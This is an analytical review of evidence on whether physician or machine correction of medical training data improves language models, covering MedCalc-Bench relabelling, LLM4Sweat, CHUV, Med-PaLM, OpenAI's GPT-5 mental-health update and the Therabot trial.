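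The cleanest experiment on correcting medical training data used MedCalc-Bench, a dataset with 10,053 training items and 1,047 test items. For each item, a model must read a patient's notes and calculate one of 55 medical scores or measurements, such as the creatinine clearance that determines the dose of gabapentin. To produce the original labels, the dataset's developers had GPT-3.5 match notes to questions and GPT-4 extract the relevant values, then used scripts to calculate the answers.

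Errors could enter at every stage. GPT-4 mistook one patient's haemoglobin value of 17.1 for albumin, a different protein that never reaches that level in a living person. One script counted the same value twice in calculating a coma score. One item applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* describes how researchers at Stanford looked for such errors in three phases:

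1. Gemini 2.5 Pro audited each test label, with access to the values and formula behind it. The model ran five times per item, and the team counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%. A physician chose seven of them to check and agreed that all seven were wrong.
2. Gemini then recalculated each answer without seeing the original label. It could search the web and run code, and it could answer "unknown" if the notes lacked a necessary value. The team generally kept an answer if at least four of five runs agreed on it.
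3. Three physicians on the team worked out the answers to 50 test items on which the old and new labels disagreed strongly. One physician handled each item, in most cases without seeing either label.

The second phase produced new labels for 887 of the test items. Of these, 220 differed from the original label by more than 5%, and another 66 were "unknown". These two groups make up 27.3% of the whole test set, and the paper concludes that at least 27% of the labels are probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

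The physicians' verdicts support a slightly lower figure. They agreed with the original label on 10 of the 50 disputed items and with the recomputed one on 37. If the original label was wrong on 80% of all 286 disputed items, that would be about 229 errors, or 22% of the test set. The share of wrong labels could be lower among items with smaller disagreements, which the physicians were less likely to see. The total number of errors could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out 160 items on which Gemini's runs disagreed and any item where both labels are wrong.

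The physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 recomputed labels. Some questions had no single right answer. Many notes covered weeks of treatment, but the question didn't specify which day's score to calculate. Other answers depended on which guideline the reader used. Older US guidance treated 80 mg of methadone a day as equivalent to 960 mg of morphine, but the current guidance treats it as equivalent to 376 mg.

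To test whether the errors affected training, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 items. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones. The item order and all settings were identical. Before training, both copies scored 28% on the 50 items the physicians had answered.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on recomputed labels | Gap in points | Source of the correct answers |
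|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed items | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 | Physicians |
| All 887 relabelled test items | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 | Gemini |
| MedQA, a set of medical exam questions | 78.2% | 78.4–79.2% | 0.2–1.0 | Exam key |
| MedCalc-Bench version 1.2 | 62.9–63.0% | 63.1–64.1% | 0.2–1.1 | Revised benchmark |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | 61.6–62.3% | 63.0–64.2% | 1.4–1.9 | Revised benchmark |

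The ranges cover two ways of sampling the models' answers. Across the last three tests, the average advantage was 0.9 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.5.

This is good evidence that correcting systematic errors in labels changes what a model learns. Only the labels differed, and the advantage on the 887 items was in the same direction in all nine combinations of settings the researchers tried. However, the effect was smaller than the amount of error might suggest. The two sets of labels disagreed on about a third of the 887 test items, but the models' scores on those items differed by only 8.7 points.

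The size of the gap on the 50 disputed items is less certain. A difference of 13.5 points is about seven items. The paper gives a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points. That is far too narrow to account for the choice of patients, and it seems to reflect variation between late checkpoints of the same two training runs. The team also selected the items because their labels disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence of the benefit on a typical question.

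The 887-item test avoids that selection but uses Gemini's labels as the correct answers. This favours the copy trained on Gemini's labels, because it could pick up Gemini's conventions, such as which day's values to use when the notes cover several weeks.

Much of the gap could also come from the model learning when not to answer. The original labels were always a number or a date, so training on them never rewarded "unknown". Since "unknown" was the correct answer to 66 of the 887 items, a model that never gave it would lose 7.4 points. The paper does not report how many of those items each copy got right. If this explains most of the gap, the result is more relevant to safety than it appears from the accuracy figures, because a chatbot that asks for a patient's weight before estimating her creatinine clearance is safer than one that makes up a number.

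Even so, the experiment measured accuracy, not harm. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the label. If a patient's true clearance is 22, an answer of 20.5 would count as wrong even though it leads to the same range of gabapentin doses. An answer of 30.2 for a patient with a clearance of 29 would count as correct, even though it moves her out of the dose range for clearances of 15 to 29.

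Gemini recomputed the training labels, and no physician corrected them. The physicians checked a sample of Gemini's work on the test set. Their checks support the claim that the new labels were better, and they gave the researchers a small test that did not depend on Gemini. The experiment is therefore evidence for correcting data by machine and having clinicians validate the result, but it doesn't show what clinicians would have added by correcting the data themselves.

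Training a third copy of Qwen on labels corrected by physicians could have tested that. If the labels disagreed as often in the training data as in the test data, about 1,480 training items were disputed. At ten minutes each, physicians could have resolved them in about 250 hours, which would have cost about $37,000 at $150 an hour. If Gemini was wrong on about a quarter of them, as it was on the 50 that physicians reviewed, they would have corrected about 385 labels.

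The study also found that reviewing a test can matter as much as reviewing training data. Grading several leading models against the original labels understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 points. A developer who cleaned the training data but kept the faulty test could have concluded that the cleaning had barely helped.

### A language model in the experts' place

*LLM4Sweat* (Lin and Wei-Kocsis, 2025) appears to report a comparison much closer to the ideal experiment. Lin and Wei-Kocsis trained small models to answer questions about hyperhidrosis (excessive sweating), with and without a stage they call expert evaluation. According to the abstract, clinical and psychological specialists assess the model's answers at this stage, and those they validate go back into the training data.

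In the experiment, a language model played the role of the specialists. The paper mentions this in its description of the data and again in its deployment plans, which list evaluation by dermatologists and psychologists as future work. The results are therefore not evidence about clinician review, though the paper attributes the improvement to "expert-in-the-loop refinement".

They are weak evidence about automated review as well. The test had 80 multiple-choice questions, so the reported accuracies correspond to the following numbers of correct answers:

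| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without "expert" stage | Fine-tuned with "expert" stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34 (42.5%) | 65 (81.3%) | 70 (87.5%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47 (58.8%) | 66 (82.5%) | 72 (90.0%) |

The extra stage added five correct answers for the smaller model and six for the larger one. Suppose the smaller model corrected five mistakes and made no new ones. If each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a new mistake, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the model also got some questions wrong that it had previously got right. Both models' answers also vary between runs because they were sampled with some randomness.

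Lin and Wei-Kocsis first fine-tuned each model on 180 synthetic cases, then added a stage with 40 validated answers, so the models with the extra stage also had 22% more training data. Using 40 unchecked answers instead would have shown whether the checking made a difference, but the paper reports no such comparison.

GPT-5 had also generated the 180 cases from the test questions, so the models may have learned material close to the test. Wu and colleagues showed how much this can inflate a score when they fine-tuned a small version of MedGemma on the published part of NOHARM. It scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the ones they had kept private. The overlap casts more doubt on the large improvement from fine-tuning than on the small one from the extra stage, because both models in the extra-stage comparison had trained on the 180 cases.

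### Models before and after clinicians' work

Larger projects did involve clinicians, but their results are harder to interpret because other things changed at the same time.

At CHUV in Lausanne, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 vignettes and completed over 12,500 evaluations, which the hospital used to adjust its model and assess the result. It reports significant improvements over the base version on 11 qualities, including safety and fairness, but its public summary gives no figures for them, so readers cannot tell whether harmful answers became slightly rarer or nearly disappeared. *Keeping humans in the loop*, Carra's slides about the project, gives slightly different totals of 231 experts and 3,394 vignettes, and describes the study as still under review.

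Comparing the adjusted model with its own base version is a sound start because it rules out the possibility that the hospital chose a better model. But the base version wasn't trained on a substitute for the clinicians' evaluations, such as the same number of preferences from an LLM judge, so the gain could have come from any further training on realistic cases. The same group of clinicians supplied the training judgments and the assessment, so the model may have learned what doctors in Lausanne like to read. Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians' preferences and safety ratings can differ, so the safety result needs its own figures.

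In 2023, Google reported clinicians' ratings of possible harm in answers from Med-PaLM and from the model it was based on. Med-PaLM had learned from examples that clinicians wrote. The comparison tested harm directly, but it didn't include a version adapted with equally careful examples from other writers. It therefore can't show how much of any difference came from the clinicians' medical knowledge and how much came from what the examples taught the model about the length and tone of a good answer.

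OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model that concerned mental health. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal responses, analysing or rating the model's answers, or advising on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, which outside experts reviewed, and used them to train the model and measure its performance.

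Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. In difficult conversations, they found fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o:

- 39% fewer when users showed signs of psychosis, mania or other severe symptoms
- 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide
- 42% fewer when users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot

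These are experts' judgments of conversations where a bad answer could be deadly, so they are more relevant to safety than an exam score. However, the reductions reflect everything OpenAI changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the clinicians' work was only one part of that. The experts also disagreed in roughly a quarter of cases about whether a response was acceptable.

A comparison between the August and October versions of GPT-5 comes closer to isolating the update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of responses that did not break the company's rules, as graded by language models:

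| Type of conversation | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Sexual exploitation | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Non-violent crime | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The first two categories improved by 65 and 47 points, far more than any other, so the work on mental health probably had a substantial effect of its own. But OpenAI built those two tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. This puts the August version at a disadvantage, because an equally good model would probably have had different weaknesses and scored higher. The tests also measure compliance with the company's own guides, which the October version had been trained to follow.

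Scores also rose for sexual exploitation and non-violent crime, which had little to do with the mental-health experts, so the update evidently included other changes. Although the October version answered people in distress more carefully, its accuracy on a test of general factual questions fell slightly, from 46% to 44%.

OpenAI also estimates that responses falling short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common in actual use. Around the same time, it expanded access to crisis hotlines, began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Such changes can protect users even if the training data stays the same, and some may have affected the estimates. The estimates are also hard to make because only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

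None of these figures separates the 170 clinicians' contribution from the rest of the project. OpenAI could have trained another version on guides and example responses written by its own staff, then asked clinicians to compare the two versions without knowing which was which. This comparison could have taken place before release, so OpenAI would not have had to withhold a safer model from users.

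### A trial with patients

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, is the only system in this section that researchers tested on patients' symptoms. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 106 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders could use Therabot for four weeks and another 104 had no access. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety.

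Those percentages are changes among the users, not differences from the control group. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and some recover without treatment. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that people with access to Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list for all three kinds of symptom, and randomisation supports attributing that difference to the access. The control group was not given a different chatbot, so the trial does not show that expert-made training data was responsible.

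The chatbot's developers first trained it on text from self-help forums, and it said, "I want my life to be over", according to The Daily Beast's *The Strange Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot*. They then tried transcripts of psychotherapy, and it picked up therapists' bad habits, such as being quick to blame a user's problems on their parents. After these failures, the team wrote its own training conversations based on established methods of therapy. In later tests, about nine out of ten responses were appropriate.

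This sequence suggests that the choice of data made a large difference. Qualified therapists had taken part in the conversations in the transcripts, but their involvement was evidently not enough. The developers needed examples of what a good therapist should say in a chat. However, development had begun in 2019, and the language models available to the team improved greatly over the following years, so some of the progress probably came from better models.

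The approach was also expensive. The project took more than 100,000 hours of expert work, according to the announcement of a Stanford talk by Nicholas Jacobson, who led it. At $150 an hour, 100,000 hours would cost $15 million, although the actual cost depends on who did the work. One clinician spending five minutes on each item could read all of MeditronFO in less than half as many hours.

The trial provides even less evidence about whether the data made Therabot safe. Researchers monitored the conversations and were ready to step in if a user was in danger or the chatbot responded badly. If the software detected suicidal thoughts, it displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. These precautions would have prevented some harm whatever the training data contained. The trial was also too small to detect rare dangers. By the rule of three, even if none of the 106 users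 had come to serious harm, the true rate of such harm could have been as high as 2.8%.

Researchers could not ethically give people with depression the version trained on forum posts to see how many came to harm. Blind ratings of answers are therefore likely to remain the best available measure of the most dangerous errors. A trial with patients could still compare two versions that had both passed a blind rating, for example one trained on conversations that experts wrote and one trained on conversations that a model wrote and another model checked.

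### What each study isolates

*ClinAlign* came closest of all the studies to isolating the effect of clinicians' corrections. It compared grading rubrics before and after doctors edited them, but it does not show what would happen if clinicians corrected training answers instead.

| Study | What differed | What it measured | Does it isolate clinician review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* | Original or machine-recomputed labels | Accuracy of medical calculations | No, because a model corrected the training labels |
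| Lin and Wei-Kocsis | 40 extra answers that a language model had validated | Accuracy on 80 questions | No, because no clinicians took part |
| *ClinAlign* | Rubrics before or after doctors' edits | General test scores and one safety score | Yes, for edits to rubrics, but without repeated runs |
| CHUV | Model before or after training on clinicians' evaluations | Ratings of 11 qualities, including safety | No, because the base version had no comparable training |
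| Med-PaLM | Model before or after learning from clinician-written examples | Clinicians' ratings, including possible harm | No, because there were no examples by other writers |
| OpenAI, expert ratings | GPT-4o or the October version of GPT-5 | Undesired responses in difficult conversations | No, because the models differed in many ways |
| OpenAI, automated tests | August or October version of GPT-5 | Compliance with the company's rules | No, because the update included other changes |
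| Dartmouth | Access to Therabot or a place on a waiting list | Patients' symptoms | No, because the control group had no chatbot |
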